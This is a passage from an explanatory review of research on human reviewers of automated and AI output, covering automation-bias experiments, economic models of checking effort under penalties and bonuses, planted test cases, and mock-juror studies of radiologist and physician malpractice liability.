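| Accuracy and process equally | Yes | 0.30 |
| Process | Yes | 0.33 |
| Nothing | No | 0.41 |

The forecasters who were not held accountable for anything did much worse than the others, but this is the weakest comparison in the study because Chang and colleagues recruited those forecasters separately, through media coverage, rather than randomly assigning them from the main pool. Their lack of training probably doesn't explain the gap, since training made no significant difference among forecasters held accountable for accuracy.

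The comparison between the process and accuracy groups is fairer, although the study's design favoured the accuracy group. The researchers judged all the groups by accuracy, but the process group had been working for a different score. The accuracy group also received feedback about three times a month, while the process group received its scores monthly.

A forecaster eventually finds out whether North Korea tested a missile, but a DWP caseworker who refuses an advance may never learn whether the claimant was honest. She has little to learn from, and her manager has no reliable outcome to judge her by, so process accountability is often the only kind available. It also helped in the tournament, where forecasters who had to justify their reasoning shared knowledge that was more useful to other people. In a benefits office, explanations that colleagues can use might help staff notice that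 the same odd referral keeps appearing in different queues.

### Experiments with automated aids

Only a few experiments have studied accountability and automation together. They build on Skitka's work for NASA, in which students using an automated aid often missed events that the aid did not flag.

The 80 students in that experiment kept a moving target centred with a joystick while they watched four gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, they had to press the right button. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. Skitka told them that the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right.

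The aid also gave six wrong instructions, for example to respond to a gauge that was in its normal range. The students followed an average of 3.92 of them, and almost a quarter followed all six. They could have avoided all of these errors by glancing at another part of the same screen. Still, students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for those without it.

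Students who agreed in a questionnaire that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map made more omission errors (correlation 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). This hints that accountability might matter, although Skitka did not vary it here.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) then tested accountability directly in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, again with students and simulated flight tasks. Students held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of omission and commission. This is the clearest evidence for the care hypothesis, because the researchers decided who would be accountable. But the students were doing a short, unfamiliar task in which checking took a second or two, whereas a caseworker may need twenty minutes to check a tenancy agreement against several months of bank statements.

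The results for professionals are less clear. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes parallel experiments with students and commercial pilots. In both groups, people who felt accountable for how they used the automation verified it more often and made significantly fewer errors. But imposing accountability on some of the pilots did not significantly change their performance.

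The finding about the pilots' feelings is a correlation, because the researchers could choose which pilots to hold accountable but couldn't control who felt accountable. Perhaps feeling accountable made pilots check their instruments. Conscientious pilots may also do both, whatever anyone tells them, or pilots who had just checked everything may have been more willing to describe themselves as accountable. An airline that threatened its pilots because of this result would be relying on the first explanation, which the experiment failed to confirm.

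The imposed accountability may also have failed because the pilots already expected to answer for their decisions when they arrived at the simulator. Pilots hold licences, and investigators examine their decisions after any serious incident, so a researcher's instructions might add little. The same could be true of radiologists, but less so of a temporary worker checking flagged invoices.

The pilots were also likely to remember seeing the evidence they would have expected to see, even when it had not been there. A manager who asks a reviewer what she looked at may therefore get an honest but wrong answer. A log of the documents she opened would be better evidence, although it can't show whether she read them.

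In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017), 52 students had to identify friends and enemies in simulated combat, with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable. Accountability seems to have helped them resist a poor aid. However, each of the four combinations of reliability and accountability probably had only about 13 students, so the result needs repeating. Few organisations would keep a system that was wrong 40% of the time, and the study did not test how much reviewers check when errors are rare.

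Wilkins tested whether accountability works when no authority figure is in the room. Forty people played a computer game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. He told half of them that he would interview them afterwards and the other half that he was not collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how much they shared and in both the players' and the partner's scores, but not in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. Accountability may therefore change what people do without changing how they rate themselves, which is another reason to be careful with the pilots' self-reports. But the comparison group thought nobody was recording the game, so the effect might come from being observed rather than from having to explain their decisions.

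### Telling people that they are responsible

An organisation's cheapest option is to write "you are responsible for this decision" on the screen. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested a similar statement on people choosing job applicants from a dashboard of AI recommendations. One group received general information about the system, another was told that it could make errors, and another was told that they were responsible for the decision. The warning about errors made people verify the recommendations more, but the statement about responsibility did not, which surprised the researchers. People who verified more also chose more suitable applicants, so the extra checking seems to have been worthwhile.

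This is consistent with the experiments in which accountability helped. Kupfer and colleagues told people they had a duty, but being accountable means expecting someone to ask about it. A reviewer can accept responsibility for a decision and still assume that nobody will ask her about it.

Skitka's second experiment for NASA had a similar result. She gave 144 students the same kind of flying task, alone or in pairs, and varied their training. Participants who were told, as usual, that they could verify the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Those told that they must verify them followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. Those who were also taught what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them followed 2.59. None of the training reduced omission errors. Adding the word "Verify" to each message on the screen made no difference either.

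Pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as people working alone, although both members knew they were responsible for monitoring the system. This is a reason for caution about rules that require two people to approve an output, such as the AI Act's rule for biometric matches. That rule is stronger in one respect, because the two people must confirm the match separately, whereas Skitka's pairs watched the same display. The second member of each pair also had a page of multiplication problems to finish.

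Effort probably explains some of these failures, since telling reviewers that they are responsible for a decision does not make it quicker to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, lists accountability among the factors that automation bias appears to vary with. It also describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people used AI suggestions on an annotation task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work.

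How much choice a reviewer has also affects how responsible she feels. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, they saw six possible actions, and an AI system let them choose from all six, four, two or only one. They had seven seconds to pick an action or reject them all. In the last emergency every action led to a crash, and the researchers then asked participants how responsible they felt.

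Participants with only one action to choose from felt less responsible than everyone else. They also made the best decisions over the first nine emergencies, because the AI had removed the wrong options. Participants with two actions felt as responsible as those with six, but were not significantly more accurate.

So a reviewer's sense of responsibility doesn't measure how well the reviewer and the system perform together. The drone study can't show whether people who feel responsible catch more errors, because the AI always left the correct action available until the final emergency, when no correct action existed. The study also didn't vary whether anyone would have to answer for a crash. It does suggest that reviewers who can only approve or refuse rarely refuse, since participants who had only one action to approve rejected it in about 3% of decisions.

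### Fewer errors, or different errors

An accountable reviewer may make fewer of the errors that get her into trouble but more of another kind. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, explain this with an example from intelligence work. Three analysts are equally good at telling countries that are building nuclear weapons from countries that are not, but they differ in how much evidence they want before raising the alarm. The one who wants the least evidence misses few weapons programmes but accuses many innocent countries. Pressure after a failure can change how much evidence an analyst wants without making her better at telling the countries apart.

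Suppose a caseworker receives 100 flagged requests, of which 20 are fraudulent. She refuses 30, and half of those are honest. Her manager then reprimands her for approving a fraudulent request. Of the next 100, which also include 20 fraudulent ones, she refuses 50, and 32 of those are honest. She now misses two fraudulent requests instead of five, but she refuses more than twice as many honest ones and is no better at telling them apart. A manager who counts only missed frauds would conclude that the reprimand worked.

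A fair test of accountability must therefore also count the mistakes people make when the system is right. Shah and Bliss's experiment is useful here because it counted wrong identifications of any kind.

Money can also have uneven effects. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points when no money was at stake and by about 11 points when money was at stake. The stakes did not make people with advice significantly more willing to admit they didn't know. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that pressure could improve or worsen people's reliance on AI advice, depending on the conditions.

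### From an interview to a lawsuit

The accountability in these experiments is all social, since participants may have to explain themselves but risk nothing worse than embarrassment. Researchers have hardly tested the effect of legal liability. When Wilkins searched the literature in 2019, he found only two published experiments on accountability and automation, the one from 2000 and the one by Shah and Bliss, and neither threatened anyone with damages or the loss of a licence. Mock-juror studies examine how a jury would judge a reviewer, not whether the thought of a jury makes her check.

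Liability might work better than an interview in some respects. Reviewers know about it before they decide, and they don't know which judge would hear the case. Negligence depends on whether they took reasonable care, which is largely about how they reached the decision. In theory, liability fits Lerner and Tetlock's conditions better than answering to a manager with a monthly target does. The stakes are also far higher, particularly for a professional who could lose her licence.

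In other respects the threat of damages looks weaker than an interview. A participant in an experiment expects the interview within the hour, while a lawsuit may come years later or never, and the employer or an insurer will usually pay. Courts also see only the decisions that someone has complained about. By the time a court sees a decision, the reviewer has signed it, like the people in the 1989 experiment who had already committed themselves and spent their effort on justification. If her employer's lawyers have told her what a good file looks like, she may write for them rather than for an unknown judge. A threat of damages therefore can't be assumed to have the same effect as an interview, only stronger.

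Newer studies are starting to separate these elements. In an earlier study of Dutch participants, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat found that people tend to follow algorithmic advice when it matches their stereotypes. *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?* describes an experiment they designed to test whether people do this less if they know before deciding that they will be held accountable.

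The most relevant experiment is still running. Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, ask people to forecast demand for products with the help of an AI tool. Some participants learn that they are responsible for the tool's errors, and others learn that an outside analytics team is. The researchers measure how far each person moves towards the AI's forecast:

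weight on advice = (final forecast − initial forecast) ÷ (AI forecast − initial forecast)

If someone first predicts sales of 100, sees the AI's forecast of 140 and settles on 120, the weight given to the AI's forecast is 20 ÷ 40, or 0.5. The weight is 0 if they ignore that forecast and 1 if they adopt it. A low weight is good only if the AI is wrong, so the researchers also record how far each final forecast was from actual demand.

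A second experiment, also with about 400 people, will split accountability into three parts: who bears the blame, whether anyone monitors the forecasts, and whether users can challenge the AI's output. It could show whether blame has an effect beyond that of monitoring, which no earlier experiment with automation has tested. It is due to end in December 2027. The participants are online volunteers with a bonus at stake, so even the "liability" condition will be much milder than a negligence claim or a hearing before a medical board.

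## How much checking can a penalty produce when the system is rarely wrong?

Nobody has tested how reviewers respond to a real threat of damages, so economists mostly use models to study it. In the simplest model, a penalty produces less checking as the system improves, because reviewers who expect to find no errors have little reason to check.

### The reviewer's choice

Suppose a system is wrong in a share p of cases. A reviewer who puts effort e into a case has a chance q(e) of catching any error in it, and the effort places a burden c(e) on her. If an error escapes, she faces an average penalty of K, so a £200,000 award after one escaped error in a hundred counts the same as a £2,000 fine after every one. If her employer or an insurer pays for her, K is much smaller.

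Each case then costs her, on average:

c(e) + p × (1 − q(e)) × K

She bears the first part every time, and the second only when the system is wrong and she misses it. She keeps checking until a little more effort costs as much as it saves:

c′(e) = p × q′(e) × K

The left side is the cost of slightly more effort, and the right side is the resulting fall in her expected penalty. Since the error rate p and the penalty K appear only as a product, K must grow as 1/p to keep her equally careful. If the system errs a tenth as often, the penalty must be ten times larger.

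Suppose that q(e) = 1 − exp(−e/5), with e in minutes, so she needs five minutes on average to find an error that is there. Her time costs £1 a minute and K is £2,000. Her best choice is to check for 5 × ln(400p) minutes, or not at all if that number is negative.

| System's error rate | Minutes of checking | Share of errors caught | Escaped errors, as a share of all cases | Penalty that would keep her checking for 15 minutes |
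|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15.0 | 95% | 0.25% | £2,000 |
| 1% | 6.9 | 75% | 0.25% | £10,000 |
| 0.5% | 3.5 | 50% | 0.25% | £20,000 |
| 0.25% | 0 | 0% | 0.25% | £40,000 |

The system at the bottom of the table is twenty times more accurate than the one at the top, but the people it judges suffer just as many errors. The improvement only saves the reviewer time. The people judged start to benefit only when the error rate falls below 0.25%. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) derives the same pattern for office workers who check AI drafts.

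If an escaped error does £2,000 of harm, the reviewer is right to stop checking, because her time is worth more than the harm it would prevent. But if a wrongly refused advance does £10,000 of harm to a family, she should spend about eight minutes on each case even with the best system in the table, and a larger penalty would make her do so. In this example, doubling K halves escaped errors and adds three and a half minutes to each case she already checks.

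### How far the example can be trusted

The 1/p rule holds for any smooth curve, as long as the penalty follows from each escaped error. The constant 0.25% doesn't.

Suppose some errors are much harder to find than others, so that the chance of still missing one after e minutes is 1/(1 + e/5). At an error rate of 5%, the reviewer would check each case for about 17 minutes and miss errors in 1.1% of all cases. At 1%, she would check for five minutes and miss errors in 0.5%. Under this assumption, a more accurate system does lead to fewer missed errors.

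Sometimes a reviewer can only check a case fully or not at all. Suppose the only useful check is a ten-minute call to the claimant's landlord, which settles the matter. The call is worth making if the expected penalty, p × £2,000, is more than the call's £10 cost, so if the system is wrong more than 0.5% of the time. The reviewer therefore calls every landlord and catches every error if the error rate is 0.6%, but calls nobody if it is 0.4%. Improving the system from 0.6% to 0.4% raises the share of final decisions that are wrong from zero to 0.4%.

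One of Lijo's results still holds if the curve changes. A reviewer who overrates the system checks no more than she should, and usually less. Suppose the true error rate in the original example is 5% but she believes it is 0.5%. She checks for 3.5 minutes instead of 15 and lets through ten times as many errors. She saves £11.50 of her time per case but adds £45 to her expected penalties, so she is also £33.50 worse off herself.

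She will not quickly correct her estimate of the error rate through experience. By Lijo's formula, she would need to check about 1,200 cases thoroughly and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is at most 0.25%.

Lijo also tested the idea on AI reviewers that checked figures in AI-written briefs. When he told them that the drafting system's error rate was a tenth of what it actually was, they checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. They also tended to check everything or nothing, as in the landlord example. This is not direct evidence about people, but it shows how much a reviewer's belief about the error rate can matter when the costs stay the same.

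### Bonuses and penalties

Most employers reward good work more readily than they fine bad work, but rewards become a problem much sooner than fines do as a system's errors become rarer. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. In their model, the employer cannot see how hard the reviewer works, so he pays her by results, and the rarer the errors are, the more he has to pay to keep her attentive. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, an employer in this position may rationally delay adopting a better system, rely on it entirely and accept its occasional failures, or choose a less reliable one that keeps people engaged. He would be better off with a system that fails in predictable kinds of cases, because reviewers could concentrate on those.

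Bonuses are so expensive because nearly every case is correct whether or not the reviewer checks it. In the example, the employer could get 15 minutes of checking at a 1% error rate by charging the reviewer £10,000 for each escaped error. She would miss one error in twenty, so she would pay once in 2,000 cases, or £5 a case on average. To get the same checking with a bonus for each correct case, he would also have to offer £10,000, and she would collect it on nearly every case.

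As the system becomes more accurate, the average cost of the penalty stays at £5 a case, but the penalty has to grow. At an error rate of 0.1% it would be £100,000, which few salaried reviewers could pay, and threatening to take more than a reviewer has gives her no extra reason to check. This is probably the most important practical limit on using personal liability to make people check.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that more sophisticated bonus schemes don't solve the problem if pay cannot fall below zero. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct answers, the average payment must grow at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the system's error rate. A more general proof covers every rule that depends only on accuracy, including random spot checks, prizes for a perfect record and comparisons with a second reviewer. Under any such rule,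 pay for a reviewer who is indifferent to risk must grow at least in proportion to log(1/p), because careful and careless reviewers have almost identical records when errors are rare.

The two bounds differ greatly in practice. If the error rate p falls from 1% to 0.01%, 1/p grows a hundredfold while its logarithm only doubles. The general proof gives a minimum, but doesn't show that any workable scheme can get close to it.

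An employer might also give up on careful work. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) models a firm whose workers can use AI to reach an acceptable standard with little effort. Careful work then costs the firm more, so the firm may make the job low-paid and low-effort, even where careful work would have created more value overall.

### Planted test cases

Yin and colleagues propose that the employer create the errors himself. In a fixed share r of cases, he makes the system's output wrong on purpose, and he pays the reviewer a bonus b if she corrects it. If she is indifferent to risk, her condition becomes:

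c′(e) = r × q′(e) × b

In the running example, planting errors in 2% of cases and paying the reviewer £1,000 for each one she catches would produce about seven minutes of checking, whatever the system's own error rate. She would catch three-quarters of the planted errors, so the bonuses would average £15 a case. If the employer instead paid her for each correct case, it would have to offer £20,000 a case to get the same effort once the system's error rate fell to 0.1%.

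Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on political survey data and protein data, and it cut the budget needed for a given precision by roughly 70% to 80%. But they simulated the reviewers and assumed how effort would affect accuracy, so it is not yet known whether real reviewers respond this way.

The scheme works only if reviewers can't recognise a planted case without checking it. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the system's past mistakes, which look natural but may be scarce. Invented errors are easier to produce but also easier to spot. A benefits office would also have to ensure that a planted refusal never reached a real claimant.

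Airports have used planted cases for more than two decades. Software called threat image projection adds pictures of guns, knives or bombs to X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices them. Real bombs are so rare that, without the planted images, managers would have almost no data on how well screeners detect them.

In 2013 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues reported on 125 newly trained American screeners, who searched simulated bags as part of their final assessment. The screeners were better at finding threats when half the bags contained one than when at most one in twenty did. After a block with many threats and full feedback, they also did better when threats became rare again. This supports the idea that a supply of known errors keeps people alert. However, the screeners had also become more willing to call a bag suspicious, which at a real checkpoint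 means searching more innocent passengers. The study didn't vary pay or penalties, so it can't show whether a bonus for finding planted threats would add anything.

### Experiments with paid reviewers

Experiments support the prediction that people check less when the system is better, but the evidence is less clear on whether this harms decisions.

The best-known experiment, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, predates today's AI systems. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs each, randomly gave them a perfect algorithm, a good one, a weaker one or none, and told them which they had. The job needed mathematical ability, and he had the applicants' test results, so he could tell which recruiters were right. Recruiters with a weaker algorithm spent longer on each CV, were less likely to accept its choice automatically, and judged applicants more accurately than those with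 a better one. These effects came mainly from the more experienced recruiters. The smooth curve in the running example cannot produce this result, but the landlord version can.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a more reassuring result from an experiment in which 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements were true. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer and could win another $20. When the AI rated a statement as certainly true, they spent about 40% less time on it than when the AI rated it as equally likely to be true or false. But the reduced effort did little harm to their accuracy. People who saw the AI's assessment got 73.5% of statements right, against a predicted 67.3% without it. In a second experiment, the researchers' predictions were accurate to within 1.6 percentage points.

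When the AI was confident, these participants would have done better to accept its answer without thinking, because they trusted their own information too much. The effort model misses this risk because it assumes that checking can only remove errors. A real reviewer can also overrule a correct output, so a penalty that makes her check more could make her decisions worse.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that paid people specifically for independent work. The 180 participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images with AI advice. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. Another earned 3 pence, plus 3 pence if they had chosen to solve the image themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus a 6 pence bonus for independent work that was available only when the AI was unsure.

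| Payment | Accepted the AI's answer outright | Accuracy | Images completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 50.5% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| Flat bonus for independent work | 13.0% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| Bonus only when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

The flat bonus almost eliminated open reliance on the AI, but much of the apparent independence was fake. Participants chose to solve the image themselves and then gave the AI's answer in 45% of cases, compared with 17% in the first group. Some admitted doing this for the bonus. Holstein and colleagues report the differences in accuracy as statistically significant, but a difference of one percentage point between groups of 60 people is weak evidence. The evidence for the targeted bonus looks stronger on images where people tend to beat the AI, where accuracy rose from 49.9% to 57.3%.

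An employer who rewards signs of independent review, such as overrides or long notes on the file, could easily get the same pretence of checking. Checking is harder to fake when the employer plants cases with errors and pays reviewers for correcting them, because he already knows the right answer.

### The limit of the working day

All these calculations assume that the reviewer has unlimited time. Naito (2026) notes in *Flow-by-Flow* that the number of cases multiplied by the minutes each one needs cannot exceed the reviewers' available minutes. When there isn't enough time, reviewers must skip some cases or check all of them less thoroughly.

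The loan-servicing reviewer who handles 300 proposals in a seven-hour day has 84 seconds for each one. If the system is wrong 5% of the time and her skills match the running example, about 3.8% of the proposals will be errors that get past her. A penalty of £2,000 would make her want to spend 15 minutes on each proposal, but she would still have only 84 seconds, even if the penalty were £2 million. The larger penalty might make her choose more carefully which proposals to read, or resign.

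Some evidence suggests that giving reviewers less time lowers the quality of their work. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get less time per application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez used planted images to study working airport screeners and found that they were less accurate in long sessions when bags arrived quickly.

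Hiring more reviewers helps, but perhaps not for long where anyone can submit material. Naito calculates that if the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the overload by only 2.6 years. This applies to places such as patent offices and courts, where AI makes it easy to produce more applications, whereas a hospital has more control over its caseload. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's total.

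### Dividing liability between user and manufacturer

If a penalty on the reviewer has these limits, lawmakers could shift some of it to the manufacturer. Economists have modelled how to divide it between manufacturer and user. In their models, the user usually both buys the system and makes the decision, like a self-employed radiologist.

Obidzinski and Oytana (2025) find in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* that the user should bear all the liability if she judges the system's accuracy correctly. She then has the right incentive to check. She will also pay more for a system that saves her from lawsuits, so the manufacturer has the right incentive to improve it even though nobody can sue him.

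A reviewer who overrates the system checks too little even when she is fully liable, because she underestimates how often she will have to pay. The manufacturer also responds to her beliefs rather than to the truth. He makes the system more accurate than is worthwhile if she exaggerates the benefit of each improvement, and invests too little if she underestimates it.

Moving some liability to the manufacturer can then help, but not always. It directly leads the user to check even less. But in some cases the manufacturer responds by making the system less accurate, and the user checks more because she trusts it less. Which effect is larger depends on details that a legislator is unlikely to know. These effects on her checking tend to matter most when the system is very reliable and she greatly overrates it. A user who believes a system is right 99.9% of the time, when it is actually right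 99% of the time, expects only a tenth of the errors it makes.

The argument for full user liability also relies on the user being able to pay the damages and being the buyer of the system. A benefits caseworker can't afford the damages and doesn't buy the system. Making her liable gives the manufacturer no reason to improve the system unless her employer also bears the cost and considers that cost when buying.

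An earlier paper, *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024), models users whose attention drifts as the system handles more situations alone. Its numerical example compares a system that needs help in 60% of situations with one that needs it in 20% but costs more to develop. The more independent system is better for society, even though the distracted user causes more harm each time it needs help.

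| System | Total cost to society | Manufacturer's profit if users pay for harm | Manufacturer's profit if he pays for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Needs help in 60% of situations | 41 | 11 | −1 |
| Needs help in 20% of situations | 39 | 7 | 1 |

If users pay for the harm, the manufacturer sells the worse system because it earns him more. Making him pay leads him to sell the better one. But he can then raise his profit from 1 to 2 by charging more, which drives away the quarter of users who undervalue the system because they don't realise their attention drifts. Those users go back to doing everything themselves, which costs society more.

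In both of these models, users know something about how good the system is before they buy it. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, assume that users can't see what the developer has spent on accuracy. The developer can't charge for unseen improvements, so he doesn't make them if only the operator is liable. If the developer is liable, he invests, but the operator may become careless because the developer will pay.

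De Chiara and colleagues conclude that making the operator liable can be better than making the developer liable only if it gets her to check the output, and only while checking is worth its cost. Once the technology is accurate enough that she would not check under either rule, the developer should be liable, because only he would still respond to it. The best rule may therefore change as systems improve. If the accuracy of the developer's technology were public, however, operator liability would work well, which is a good argument for publishing error rates.

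De Chiara and colleagues also consider a compromise in which the developer pays if the operator can prove that she checked, and the operator pays if she can't. This gives her a stronger reason to check than either of the other rules, but part of that reason is to avoid liability rather than to find errors. In low-risk work she may check an output she would have accepted anyway, just so that the developer would have to pay for any harm. The worse she is at spotting errors, the more tempting this becomes, because a check that finds nothing still protects her.

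## Does fear of blame lead reviewers to question the system or to agree with it?

Fear of blame can do either, depending on which mistakes get a reviewer into trouble. A radiologist who fears a lawsuit has good reason to agree with an AI system when it raises an alarm and to doubt it when it finds nothing. Elected judges seem to respond to this kind of pressure. Most of the evidence on doctors comes from mock jurors, so it shows whom people blame, not how doctors respond.

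### Two ways to be wrong

A reviewer can follow the system's output or override it, and the output can be right or wrong.

| | The output is right | The output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She follows it | Correct decision | Escaped error |
| She overrides it | A new error of her own | Error caught |

Suppose she sees a chance w that the output is wrong. She expects an amount of blame F for following a wrong output and O for overriding a correct one, after allowing for the chance that nobody notices. Following then exposes her to w × F on average, and overriding to (1 − w) × O. Overriding is safer for her if:

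w > O ÷ (F + O)

If overriding a correct output and following a wrong one bring equal blame, a reviewer who wants to minimize blame overrides whenever she thinks the system is more likely wrong than right. If overriding a correct output brings three times as much blame, she overrides only if she thinks the chance that the system is wrong is above 75%. If following a wrong output brings three times as much, the threshold is 25%.

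A high bar for overriding the system is reasonable if wrong overrides do more harm than wrong agreement. It is a problem if wrong overrides are merely easier to see. Suppose a benefits office, unlike DWP, shows its caseworkers which requests the model has flagged. If a caseworker approves a flagged request that turns out to be fraudulent, the money is gone and the file shows that she ignored a warning. If she refuses an honest claimant, he may give up, and no one may notice the mistake. She will therefore tend to agree with the flags, even if wrong refusals do more harm.

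### When a radiologist misses what the AI found

In 2025 Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues published an experiment with 1,334 adults. Each participant read about a patient suing a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but the researchers varied whether an AI system had read the scan, what it had found, and whether participants learned its error rate.

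| What the AI did | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| Also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| Also missed it, error rate disclosed | 34% | 56% |
| Found it | 73% | 79% |
| Found it, error rate disclosed | 49% | 73% |

The radiologist got little protection from an AI that made the same mistake, since the differences from the version without AI could be due to chance. She was blamed much more when the AI contradicted her. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein comments that missing something the AI found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

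Telling participants the AI's error rate helped in the brain-bleed case. Dismissing an alarm looks less reckless to someone who knows how many of the AI's alarms are false. In the cancer case the effects were much smaller and may be due to chance, so hospitals shouldn't rely on disclosure to protect their staff.

Radiologists had a version of this problem before AI. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin's observation that once someone has pointed out an abnormality, jurors find it hard to excuse a specialist who missed it. An AI system points out the abnormality before the radiologist signs the report. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions keep a permanent record of the AI's findings on the images, so a patient's lawyer could easily show that the radiologist disagreed.

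In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (2026), Bernstein and colleagues then tested whether a radiologist's workflow affects how people judge her. All 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. In one version, she read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, she read it both before and after seeing the result. Among participants who read the single-reading version, 106 of 142 (75%) said she had failed in her duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) among those who read the double-reading version.

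The second figure is close to the 56% who sided with the patient in the earlier study when there was no AI. Reading the scan first may therefore remove most of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI, although the two figures come from separate studies. It is unclear whether participants gave the radiologist credit for the extra reading or for forming her own opinion first. According to AJMC (2026), a journal on managed care, nobody knows whether a double reading would protect her if the AI had missed the bleed too.

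The extra reading did not help the patient in the story. In a real hospital it might catch more errors, but it takes time. It also commits the radiologist to an answer before she sees the AI's. In Tetlock's 1989 experiment, accountable people who had already stated a position mostly looked for reasons they were right. A routine that protects radiologists in court could therefore make some of them slower to accept a correct alarm.

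All of these stories concern an abnormality that the radiologist missed. Trusting a false alarm and sending a healthy patient for more tests is much less likely to end in a lawsuit. Suppose a radiologist expects 20 times as much blame for a missed bleed as for a needless follow-up. If the AI flags a bleed, dismissing the alarm is safer for her only if she is more than 95% sure that it is false. If the AI finds nothing, she might expect only 14 times as much blame for a missed bleed, because jurors are more lenient when the AI missed it too. Ordering a follow-up is still safer for her whenever she sees more than about a 7% chance of a bleed. Fear of blame therefore leads her to agree with the AI when it raises an alarm and to question it when it finds nothing.

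In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, says that disagreeing with AI has become too risky for radiologists, and that patients bear the anxiety and discomfort of the extra tests this caution leads to.

### When the AI recommends an unusual treatment

Legal scholars had worried about a different kind of defensive behaviour, in which doctors reject an AI's unusual advice, even when it is good, because malpractice law favours standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) examined this concern using an invented ovarian cancer patient. The hospital's AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times as much. The doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed in every version.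 Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where judges usually rely on an independent, court-appointed medical expert. They recruited physicians at four German university hospitals to stand in for those experts, and German adults for comparison.

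| AI's advice and doctor's response | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| High dose, accepted | High | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| High dose, rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | High | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

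In 2020, doctors who gave the same dose were rated 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended it, whichever dose it was. Giving the standard dose raised a doctor's rating by only 0.68 points, whether or not the AI had recommended it. American jurors would apparently not reward a doctor for rejecting unusual advice to be safe.

In 2023, the AI's support made a difference of only 0.42 points among American participants. Tacconelli and colleagues describe this as a successful replication, and the four outcomes did stay in the same order, but the effect was about two-thirds smaller than in the original study. People may have become less impressed by AI, though the wording of the question had also changed slightly.

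The German physicians were more lenient than either group of laypeople. They were hardest on the doctor who rejected standard advice and gave the high dose. They rated a doctor who overruled the AI to give the standard dose slightly lower than one who gave that dose on the AI's advice, but this difference could be due to chance. Overriding an AI to follow ordinary practice may therefore be fairly safe in a German court. The evidence is thin because the analysis included only 248 physicians, who may have less specialist and courtroom experience than the experts courts appoint.

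In both countries, participants judged one short scenario alone, without hearing from opposing experts or other jurors. They also knew that the patient had been harmed. A real doctor has to consider how likely harm is, since a patient who comes to no harm has little reason to sue. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor who is convinced the AI's advice will hurt the patient should reject it, even though a jury might be kinder to one who followed it.

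### Do doctors act on this?

These attitudes can change medical care only if doctors expect them and adjust their decisions. According to *Radiologist burnout*, more than half of breast radiologists in one survey named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. In a European survey, 41% of respondents expected radiologists to be legally responsible when an AI system causes harm.

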